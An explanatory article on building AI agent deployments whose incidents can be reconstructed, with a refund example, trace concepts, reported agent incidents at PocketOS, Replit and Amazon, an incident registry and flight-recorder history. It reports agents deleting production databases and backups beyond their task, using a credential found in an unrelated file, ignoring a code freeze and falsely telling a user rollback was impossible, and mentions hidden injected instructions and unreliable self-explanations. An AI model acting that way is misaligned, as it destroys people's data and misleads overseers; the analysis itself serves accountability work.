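# Designing AI agent deployments so that incidents can be reconstructed

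## What it means to reconstruct an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a payment interface. Companies now let agents edit databases, send email and move money, and agents sometimes do these things wrongly. Reconstructing an agent's actions means establishing afterwards, from evidence, what the agent did, what it saw, on whose authority it acted and why. Deployments vary widely in how much reconstruction they allow. A deployment's reconstructability depends mostly on what its designers arranged to record before anything went wrong.

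The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model writes and returns the results. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to last action. At each step the model works from a context, which is everything the harness gives it at that moment: instructions, history, retrieved documents and results of earlier tool calls. The trace is the ordered record of the run's model inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, and an agent can work without one being kept.

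### The refund example

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer who has returned a coat that cost $84.20 asks for the money back. The run takes 12 steps. In the first three, the agent opens the request and finds the customer's account and order. At step 4, it calls a tool to look up the amount paid, and the tool returns "8420" with no currency or unit. The system behind that tool uses cents. Over the next four steps, the agent reads the returns policy, confirms that the parcel arrived, checks that the customer hasn't already received a refund, and drafts a note for the file. At step 9, it calls the refund tool, which uses dollars, and issues $8,420. It then emails the customer, saves the note, and closes the request.

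Nothing crashed, every call was well formed, and every tool returned a success status. The mistake occurred at step 4 and cost money at step 9, but the shop's finance team didn't notice until the end of the month.

### Four questions, and a log that settles one

An investigator needs to establish what the agent did, what it saw at the time, on whose authority it acted, and why it acted. Other lists differ slightly. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) includes which policy applied and omits what the agent saw. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) adds the outside component that influenced the result.

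By default the shop has an application log. Its payment service writes a line like this for each request:

`2026-11-03 14:02:17 POST /refunds order=5512 amount=8420.00 currency=USD caller=refund-agent status=200`

That establishes what the agent did, at least at the step that cost money. Many logs don't establish even this much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable. A log that the agent writes about itself is weaker still, because by default there is no independent record to check it against. In a worked example in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the agent's own log shows three emails and the mail gateway's log shows four.

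The payment log does not record what the agent saw. It contains neither the "8420" from step 4 nor the tool description that failed to mention cents. According to *MI9* (2025), a proposal for governing agents while they run, conventional monitoring captures web responses, database delays and service calls but misses what the agent retrieved from memory, when its goal changed and how it chained its tools. Even software built for agents can leave out what the agent saw. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the disk traces of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. They found rich records of conversations and tool calls, but not the context that the model had worked from, because OpenClaw assembles it for each step and does not store it.

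The `caller` field in a log line names only a credential, which doesn't establish that the caller had authority to act. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a finding of valid delegated authority requires a record showing that, at the moment of use, the authority had been granted, had not been revoked and covered the action. A bare action log shows only the use, even if the log is proven unaltered. Janssen argues from definitions, and a planned comparison in which expert panels work from different kinds of record has no results yet. Approval is also part of establishing authority. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database, after which investigators must determine which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a human approved it.

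Actions are harder to reconstruct when agents work in a chain. One agent may split up a human's request, a second may fetch documents and a third may make the final call. Even if each agent has a valid identity, the link back to the request can be lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "attribution gap".

Reconstructing an agent's actions also means establishing why it took them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example from database repair. In two runs, an agent makes identical tool calls to check the same network component at the same step. In one run it is working through the layers of the system in order, and in the other it has spotted a telltale code in an error message. The refund has the same problem with more at stake. The agent may have read cents as dollars, or it may have followed an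 instruction that the customer hid in the refund request. The log line would be the same in both cases, but the shop would need a different fix for each.

### Finding and guessing

An investigator could guess the answer from the refund, since a factor of exactly 100 is a strong hint, but a correct guess is still not a finding. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the two.

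Yun and colleagues used saved runs of an agent in a simulated bank. In one, the agent reads a bill containing an account number, sends money to that account and cites "in-3" as its basis. A table matches such labels to stored records, and without it a reader can't confirm that "in-3" is the bill. The researchers gave language models the log with and without the table and asked which records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, there was not enough evidence to identify the source without the table. One model, Sonnet, named a source anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct. A test that scored only correctness would have counted those 22 answers as successes, even though Sonnet lacked the evidence to support them.

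So "the record does not settle this" has to be an allowed answer. The same study covers which values appeared in which records and what the agent cited, and makes no claim about what happened inside the model.

### Monitoring, recovery, replay and explanation

Monitoring happens during a run and can change it. A monitor at step 9, for example, might have held a refund that was a hundred times the purchase price. Reconstruction starts after the run ends and often uses the same data for a different purpose. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes monitoring tools, which use logs as operating data, from forensic investigation, which uses them as evidence for findings that may have to withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator.

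Reconstructing an incident is different from recovering from it, which means undoing the damage. If the shop gets its $8,336 of overpayment back, it has recovered, but it may still not know what to fix before the next customer writes in. Likewise, a perfect account of the run would not return the money. Designers of recovery need a sound state to go back to and a way to choose between a retry, a rollback and a resumption, which *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats as separate operations with separate preconditions. An investigator needs the bad state, which a hasty rollback can wipe out. Undoing a command also may not undo its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a software release, which stays public after someone reverts the file on the original machine.

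Replay means re-executing a run with its recorded inputs and results fed back in the original order. It is one of several ways to reconstruct an agent's actions, and an investigator can often learn a lot by reading the records.

An explanation is a claim about causes. Anyone can make one without evidence, and a model will readily give one if asked afterwards. Many models also write out reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought. This is useful evidence, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) warns that an agent could learn to produce "reason-shaped records" if its developers rewarded it for leaving convincing ones. Reconstruction supplies the facts that an explanation has to fit, but more than one explanation may fit them. *Incident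 Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and the refund plausibly has all three: instructions that never mentioned units, a tool that returned a number without units, and a model that misread it. The shop will decide which of them to call "the cause" partly according to which it can fix.

### A ladder of reconstructability

Reconstructability comes in degrees. For the refund they run roughly like this, each rung taking more preparation than the one before:

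1. Outcome. The shop knows that $8,420 went out, and to whom. It may not know that an agent sent it.
2. Actions. The shop has all 12 steps in order, with the arguments of each tool call. It can see the refund call at step 9 and the lookup at step 4.
3. Inputs. For every action, the shop can produce what the model had in its context. An investigator can read the bare "8420" and check that nothing else in view mentioned cents.
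4. Replay. The shop can re-execute the run from the record. No money moves, because the harness supplies the stored response where it once called the refund tool.
5. Causal test. The shop can change one input, say by making step 4 return "8420 cents", and see whether the agent still refunds $8,420.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) points out that replaying an authorization decision requires only enough recorded state to check the decision again, not a reconstruction of the whole outside world.

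The causal test is harder because the agent has to act again from the point of the change, and it may not act the same way twice. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they held fixed everything they could control. Given the same request for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which measures how well a reviewer can diagnose failed runs, repeats its test several times because one rerun proves little. Each time, it resets the environment to just before a step the reviewer names, executes the reviewer's action in place of the agent's, and lets the agent continue alone. The score is the fraction of replays in which the agent completes the task correctly.

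The ladder does not cover authority, which has to be checked separately at every rung. The shop could replay the run perfectly and still not know who had allowed refunds of that size. This is a reason to prefer the scheme in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), which replaces rungs with a list of eight properties, including the recoverability of actions, the recoverability of permissions and the possibility of counterfactual replay. It treats the absence of any one property as a limited gap. That fits real deployments better, since they tend to satisfy some properties well and others not at all. The ladder's advantage is that a designer can require a specific rung.

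A small pilot by Solozobov suggests that current trace formats give an incomplete record of an agent's decisions. Solozobov ran one worked example from each of six vendors' formats through the same tool and checked which properties of a decision a reader could recover. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the format. The pilot had a single annotator and used illustrative examples instead of production traces, so the percentages deserve little weight.

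Even a limited reconstruction can be very useful. Suppose the shop has lost the trace but has a complete log from the payment gateway, through which every refund must pass. If that log contains one oversized refund, the agent made at most one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines reconstructability as the ability to limit what could have happened using the surviving records, even if they don't show exactly what did. The inference fails if the gateway log is incomplete, so the records must also let a reader distinguish an event that did not happen from one that nobody recorded.

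### The claim in dispute

Most people would agree that records are useful. The disputed claim is that reconstructability should be a design requirement alongside prevention, and that failing to meet it should be able to block a deployment.

"Can block" means that even if an agent does well in testing, a team does not launch it without showing that the team would reach the required rung, and settle the question of authority, for the agent's consequential actions. The claim does not specify the rung. An agent that drafts replies for a human to send presumably needs a lower one than an agent that issues refunds. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes a rule of this kind, under which the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. "Beside prevention" means that spending limits, approvals and restricted permissions all stay. Li and colleagues likewise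 class auditability as a control for detection and accountability that complements preventive ones.

In practice, the claim means that deployments need forensic readiness, the older discipline of arranging usable evidence before an incident at acceptable cost. Nian and colleagues come closest to the claim in print. They argue that auditability should be a "first-class" design requirement and that no agent system can be accountable without it, though they use the term more broadly, to include whether an auditor can check compliance with policy mechanically. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* goes further than either: "Missing evidence is not an observability gap; it is an authorization failure." On that view, an agent has no right to take an action that leaves no record.

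The main rival view is that effort should go into preventing failures and that records are a by-product. Tools for observing agents are "inherently retrospective", as *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) puts it, and do not change what an agent does while it runs. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) report that their system, which feeds an agent's telemetry straight into enforcement, prevented 98.3% of violations in 5,000 synthetic test flows, compared with 27.1% for dashboard monitoring alone. A dashboard was bound to do badly on a measure of prevention, but prevention is the right measure for someone who holds the rival view.

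Supporters of the rival view would put a $500 cap in the shop's refund tool. The call at step 9 would then have failed, and nobody would have needed to find out about the cents issue. Supporters of the claim would also install the cap, but they would not consider the shop ready to launch without a trace, whereas supporters of the rival view would.

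## What early agent failures left behind for investigators

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 provide a first test of that disagreement. In each, an agent reportedly deleted something people relied on, and outsiders have had to piece together what happened from statements by customers, vendors and journalists.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production (live) database on a volume, or virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. Its coding agent ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with the programming tool Cursor as the harness. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the day after the deletion.

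By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. To do that it needed an API token, a secret string that authorizes a program's requests, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume that held the production data. Railway's system deleted the volume and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

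Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane wrote on Saturday, April 25, 2026 that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", meaning Friday, April 24. The *Cursor* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) says the deletion happened on that Saturday.

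Crane's "30+ hours" was the time from the deletion to the moment of writing, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage, but by the time Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The missing data took about two days to come back. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane on the Sunday and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

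Some coverage says that PocketOS never recovered all its data. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the last three months of records as permanently lost, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes the restoration but says that a three-month gap remained. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was back "with all their data". Crane also announced the recovery, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces. Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so their agreement suggests that the recovery probably happened, though "all" is Railway's word. The supposed gap matches the state of PocketOS before the restoration and most likely comes from Crane's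 first post. Railway had offsite copies, which it keeps for disasters such as the loss of a data center.

The records were split between companies. Crane had the conversation in Cursor and published the deletion command. Railway had the request as it arrived. Abdelwahab confirms the command and adds that the token had account-wide access. Cursor and Anthropic were most likely to have the context behind the request. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware found no public statement from either.

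That is enough to establish what the agent did, but only partly whether it had the authority to do it. The token technically allowed the agent to delete the volume, and by Crane's account nobody had asked for a deletion, but Crane and Railway disagree about why the token had such broad access. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

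Nobody has published the step at which the agent obtained the volume's ID, so what it saw is still unknown. If the word "production" appeared next to the ID, the model acted despite it. If there was no label, whoever designed that output should add one. This is the same problem as the missing currency unit in the refund example, and only the stored context would show whether the label was there.

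Even so, a delay before deletion would have helped PocketOS far more than a better trace. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but its API erased them immediately. Railway extended the delay to the API within days, and to do so it needed to know only which command had arrived and by what route. Narrower tokens seem a less certain remedy. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where they work but not which operations they permit, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

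Railway also knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its help forum, a customer reports losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replies that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the dashboard. No investigation was needed to find this hazard, which Railway had documented but not yet removed.

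### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and another against destructive commands, said it had broken both, and listed what it had failed to check. Crane called the reply a confession and presented it as testimony: "This is the agent on the record, in writing." The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism because some came from the chatbot itself.

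The Verge was right to be wary of the model's explanation. When the model deleted the volume, its context presumably held a task, a credential error and some rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a new output from a different context, which now included the deletion and Crane's question. The model can infer a plausible motive from the transcript, much as Crane could, but nothing in this process ensures that its answer matches what led to the deletion.

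If asked afterwards about the $8,420, the shop's refund agent would probably give a mix-up of cents and dollars as the cause, even if the real cause was a hidden instruction.

Models also apologize readily. The blog AI Weirdness got ChatGPT to apologize for its part in hiring a giraffe as a chief executive, though the conversation it apologized for had never taken place. Users keep receiving such apologies. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model's answers about its own capabilities can vary even when the prompt is identical.

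An investigator should still keep the confession, because other records can check most of it.

| What the agent wrote afterwards | What would check it |
| --- | --- |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands | The stored context for the step that made the call |
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's messages in the trace |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | The tool calls before the deletion |
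| It had not checked whether environments shared the volume | The same tool calls, with their results |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning that the model wrote before the call, if anyone kept it |

Crane did part of this work and found the rules the agent cited consistent with PocketOS's project rules and with Cursor's documented wording. But the rule about destructive commands concerns git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent extended the rule to database volumes in its reply, and no public evidence shows that it made this connection earlier.

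Only the last row of the table would explain the deletion, and it's the hardest to check. Chain of thought is imperfect evidence too, but the outcome can't have shaped reasoning written before the call. If the model had written "this volume belongs to staging" before it deleted anything, the guess would be much more credible.

### Replit, July 2025

In an earlier case, a check showed that the agent's account was wrong. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

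The agent gave two accounts of the deletion. At first it told Lemkin that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear it. Later, in a message that 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes, it wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it had panicked. It also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Hackaday (2025) nevertheless repeated the error as fact, writing that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

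SaaStr calls the false claim deception but also offers a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without it, the agent could easily have made up an answer. Investigators would need to know what was in the agent's context when it answered to tell whether it lied or guessed.

The order of events is also unclear. The agent supposedly panicked because its database queries came back empty, and then ran the command that emptied the database. That would mean the database looked empty before the command ran. An earlier step may have already cleared the data, the queries may have been faulty, or the model may have generated the account of panic afterwards to fit the facts. A timestamped trace of the queries and their results would probably settle this in minutes.

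Such a trace would have been easier to assemble here than at PocketOS, because Replit was in a position to read nearly everything. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using its agent and database, according to the Fast Company interview reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", NDTV reported. SaaStr's later account of Replit's response describes new product features but gives no findings about the sequence of events. In it, SaaStr also asks the industry for audit trails that would show a compliance team what an agent did and why.

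A customer who used Replit's rollback feature to rescue the data could also have removed the agent conversation from the workspace, since documentation quoted by The Stack says that a rollback covers both database changes and "AI conversation context". Questioning the agent can also affect its later answers, because each demand becomes part of the context. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke describes how Lemkin had the agent write a groveling apology to Replit's support team, and argues that forcing admissions out of a model is a bad idea. An investigator should copy the trace before restoring anything or questioning the agent.

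Lemkin had not realized that development work and live data shared a single database. Replit responded by automatically separating the two and confining the agent to the development side by default. With those changes, the same command would have destroyed test data instead of live data.

### Amazon's Kiro and a disputed cause

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent had concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not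 AI".

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent did, and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. Amazon's statement omits Kiro's actions, so it does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer's role may have been too broad, and the agent may also have used it badly. Amazon made the same distinction in March 2026, after an outage on its retail site. An engineer there had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI".

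Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been at the center of two outages. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The remaining dispute is about which part of Amazon it affected.

A good record could settle most directly whether anyone authorized the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization before any action by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources say that the engineers let the agent work without intervention and that no second person had to approve the change. A log of approvals, with names and times, would show whether the engineer approved the deletion or someone had switched the requests off.

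Amazon may well have such a log. The Financial Times mentions an internal postmortem, and Amazon's statement refers to a formal review process called Correction of Error. Outsiders cannot read the postmortem or the evidence behind it, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the deletion as reported and disputed, although the automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause. Individual customers can also lack access to the records they need. In *Formal Complaint Regarding Deletion of a Critical Project File*, Tolochko had to ask Google on a developer forum to consult its "internal logs and records" about a lost file.

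A second approver would probably have stopped the deletion, and AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon says the outage was small and no customer inquired about it, but the argument over its cause has lasted. Records that someone outside Amazon could read would have helped more than prevention in settling that argument.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Three well-known cases are a poor guide to how agents usually fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. The researchers searched 17 channels, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records and the press, and merged duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. They required a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation for each record, and set aside 52 leads that lacked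 such support. One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person reviewed all of them but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often independent reviewers would agree.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
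| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the registry therefore consists of weaknesses that people found or demonstrated, nearly always without harming anyone. The 92 failures without an attacker are closest to the cases above, and Replit's deletion is in the registry. These failures include destructive shell commands, agents publishing material without being told to, and physical machines going wrong. Safety tests can miss this group completely. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases, and found that every test case depends on an attacker planting instructions in something the agent reads.

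The gaps in the registry matter more for reconstruction than the totals. In 390 of the 487 records, the public sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's level of tool access in any record. Information about authority, reversibility and financial loss was too sparse to analyze. Public reports rarely contain the facts needed to judge whether prevention or better records would have helped more across the whole set.

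It can't be used to estimate failure rates either, because it samples what people disclose, and people rarely disclose that a control worked. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells security products for agents.

The same bias affects the verdicts on PocketOS and Replit. Both incidents became famous partly because the damage was sudden and a simple control was obviously missing, so they were bound to make prevention look good. A quiet error like the shop's oversized refund would probably never reach a newspaper or a registry. A trace would be most useful in that kind of incident, but there is almost no public evidence about such incidents.

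## What flight recorders show about designing for investigation

Aviation has a much longer public history of investigations than AI does. Airliners have carried crash-protected recorders for more than sixty years, and investigators, regulators, pilots and bereaved families have argued openly about what the recorders should capture, how long they should keep the recordings and who may hear them. Proposals to record AI agents often compare such recording to flight recorders.

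### Two recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder stores timed measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine thrust and the positions of switches and control surfaces. Its cockpit voice recorder stores radio traffic and the sounds of the cockpit. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's latest rule on voice recorders (FAA, 2026), the microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the pilots. It picks up engine noise, stall warnings and clicks as well as speech, and investigators can learn from the speech what the pilots intended and what they had noticed.

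In an agent's trace, tool calls and their results roughly correspond to flight data. The chain of thought, if it is saved, roughly corresponds to the cockpit voice recording, because it was also produced before the outcome.

After a series of crashes in the 1950s involving the Comet, the first jet airliner, the Australian chemist David Warren proposed recording speech and instrument readings together. His prototype held about four hours of both on steel wire. Early American data recorders scratched a handful of measurements into metal foil. Voice recorders followed in the United States in 1966 and at first kept only 30 minutes.

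The memory sits inside an armored, insulated capsule, usually near the tail, which tends to hit the ground last. Under current standards the capsule must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month under deep-sea pressure. The capsule doesn't always protect the memory. The Boeing 787 carries two units, one forward and one aft, each storing both data and sound. After an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025, searchers found the aft unit on a rooftop with its memory card badly damaged, according to NE Herald's *Tail section under lens in Air India AI 171 crash probe*. Investigators got their data from the forward unit.

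A flight recorder receives copies of the aircraft's signals and sends nothing back, so the aircraft can keep flying if the recorder fails. The newest designs have their own battery and keep recording if the aircraft's electrical system fails. Pilots can cut a recorder's power, but they can't rewrite what it has stored. An agent's log of its own actions isn't protected from being rewritten by the agent.

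### Two hours of sound

US rules have long required data recorders to keep 25 hours of flight data, but until recently they allowed voice recorders to keep only two hours of sound. When a voice recorder fills up, it records over its oldest sound. If a crash cuts the power, the recorder stops and preserves the two hours before the crash. But if the aircraft lands safely after an incident and someone leaves the power on, the recorder keeps running and eventually records over the incident.

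On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut power to the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the audio from the flight. In a letter later that month, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2024), the independent US accident investigator, wrote that the recording would have been "critical" for analyzing conditions in the cockpit, the opening of the cockpit door, the crew's trouble communicating and the alarms they heard.

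The investigators still determined from physical evidence that the panel came off because four bolts were missing. They traced the omission to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without putting the bolts back. They could not establish who did the work, because Boeing had no paperwork for it and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. A repair record made months before the accident would have helped explain the blowout more than the lost cockpit audio. Similarly, if designers record only what an agent does, investigators may be unable to tell who changed its tools the month before an incident.

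In the same letter, the NTSB listed at least 14 investigations since 2018 that were hampered by overwritten voice recordings. Seven involved runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway when it should not have been. These are near misses, so the aircraft usually continues its flight, and in some of the listed cases the authorities heard about the incursion late.

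Another near miss prompted the NTSB to ask for longer recordings. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus lined up to land at San Francisco on a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. It descended below 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach. Investigators still identified several safety problems, but the FAA notes that they had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions or perceived their surroundings.

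Even a 25-hour recording would not cover every delay. The FAA lists a 46-hour delay in notification for the San Francisco incident and a four-day delay for a loss of pitch control at Austin in 2013. A recorder runs only when it has power, but an airliner in normal service would probably reach 25 hours of recording within four days. How long records are kept should depend on how long people take to notice that something went wrong, which for agents can be far longer than a run. The shop in the refund example noticed its loss at the end of the month.

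### The 25-hour rule

The FAA's final rule, published on February 2, 2026, raises the minimum recording time from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. The change takes effect in three stages.

| Aircraft | Must record 25 hours if built from |
| --- | --- |
| Airline aircraft, and other aircraft designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | May 16, 2025 |
| Aircraft with 29 seats or fewer and a maximum takeoff weight of at least 59,525 pounds | February 2027 |
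| Lighter aircraft outside the first group | February 2, 2029 |

Congress had already set the first date in a May 2024 law. Years earlier, Europe's regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global standards, had chosen 25 hours of recording for heavy aircraft built from 2021.

The rule exempts aircraft already in service, which the FAA puts at 23,273. The 2024 law requires operators to refit airliners by May 2030, but airlines fly only about 7,800 of these aircraft. Most of the others, largely business jets and smaller charter aircraft, can probably keep two-hour recorders until they retire. When the FAA proposed the rule, the NTSB objected to the exemption because an airplane can serve for more than 40 years, and it wanted about 13,500 airplanes refitted. The FAA answered that new recorders for the whole existing fleet would cost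 about $582 million before installation, whereas the only added cost for an aircraft under construction is the difference in price between two recorder models.

That difference is at most $5,209. Across all new aircraft over 20 years, it totals $69.7 million after discounting, or $6.6 million a year. The FAA could not estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, so it calculated a break-even point. It valued each prevented death at $13.7 million and concluded that preventing five deaths "at any time in the next 20 years" would cover the cost.

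This is too generous, because it compares a discounted cost with an undiscounted benefit. Preventing five deaths would justify the cost only if they were prevented almost immediately. If the benefit were spread evenly, a cost of $6.6 million a year would require preventing about half a death each year, or roughly ten over the whole period. Ten is still a small number for some 30,000 new aircraft, and the cost estimate is an upper bound. The rule looks worthwhile on these figures, but they aren't evidence that it will save anyone.

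Investigators will never hear most of what the recorders capture. The FAA expects about 28,000 aircraft to carry recorders over the next three years, and it receives recorded information in about 75 cases a year.

Pilots and their unions objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds, an issue that 37 commenters raised. Some feared that employers, prosecutors or litigants would use the recordings against crews. A longer recording also captures earlier flights unrelated to the incident. Others argued that pilots who expect to be overheard will speak less freely. Crews catch each other's mistakes by talking, so this could make flying slightly more dangerous.

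The FAA replied that its own regulations bar it from using the recordings for fines or action against a pilot's license, and that nobody has reported it misusing or leaking one. It judged that the benefit to investigations outweighed the remaining concern. But the agency has no control over how a recorder is used once it goes back to its owner, and it told pilots to raise that matter with the airlines, so its reply offers little to pilots who worry about what their employers might do with the recordings.

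### Air India 171

A complete recording can still leave the main question open. On June 12, 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed moments after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later.

The recorders gave a precise sequence. In StratPost's *Timeline*, compiled from that report, the aircraft lifts off at 08:08:39, and three seconds later both fuel control switches go from RUN to CUTOFF. According to the passage DW quotes, the switches moved one second apart, and the engines then lost thrust. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not.

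Investigators therefore knew within weeks what had stopped the engines, but not what had moved the switches. A data recorder registers a switch's position but not what moved it, so a deliberate act, a slip and some kinds of fault could all leave the same entry. The voice recording doesn't settle the question either, because the denial on it may be true, a lie or a mistake. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the preliminary report contained no conclusion.

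The investigators have since had to look beyond the recorders. The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages* (2026) describes a July 2026 court filing that lists interviews with other 787 pilots, technicians, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. The AAIB had also carried out a psychological autopsy, without identifying its subject, and was waiting for analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit. US officials had told Reuters in 2025 that the cockpit dialogue supported the view that the captain cut the fuel. The AAIB said it was too early for definite conclusions.

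Reports conflict about which aircraft's fuel control switch was cleared. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reports that investigators cleared the locking mechanism on Flight 171, the aircraft that crashed. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), published the same day, describes a Boeing test that followed a pilot's complaint on a different flight in February 2026. The second report is more specific about why the test took place. If it is right, the result provides little evidence about the switches on Flight 171.

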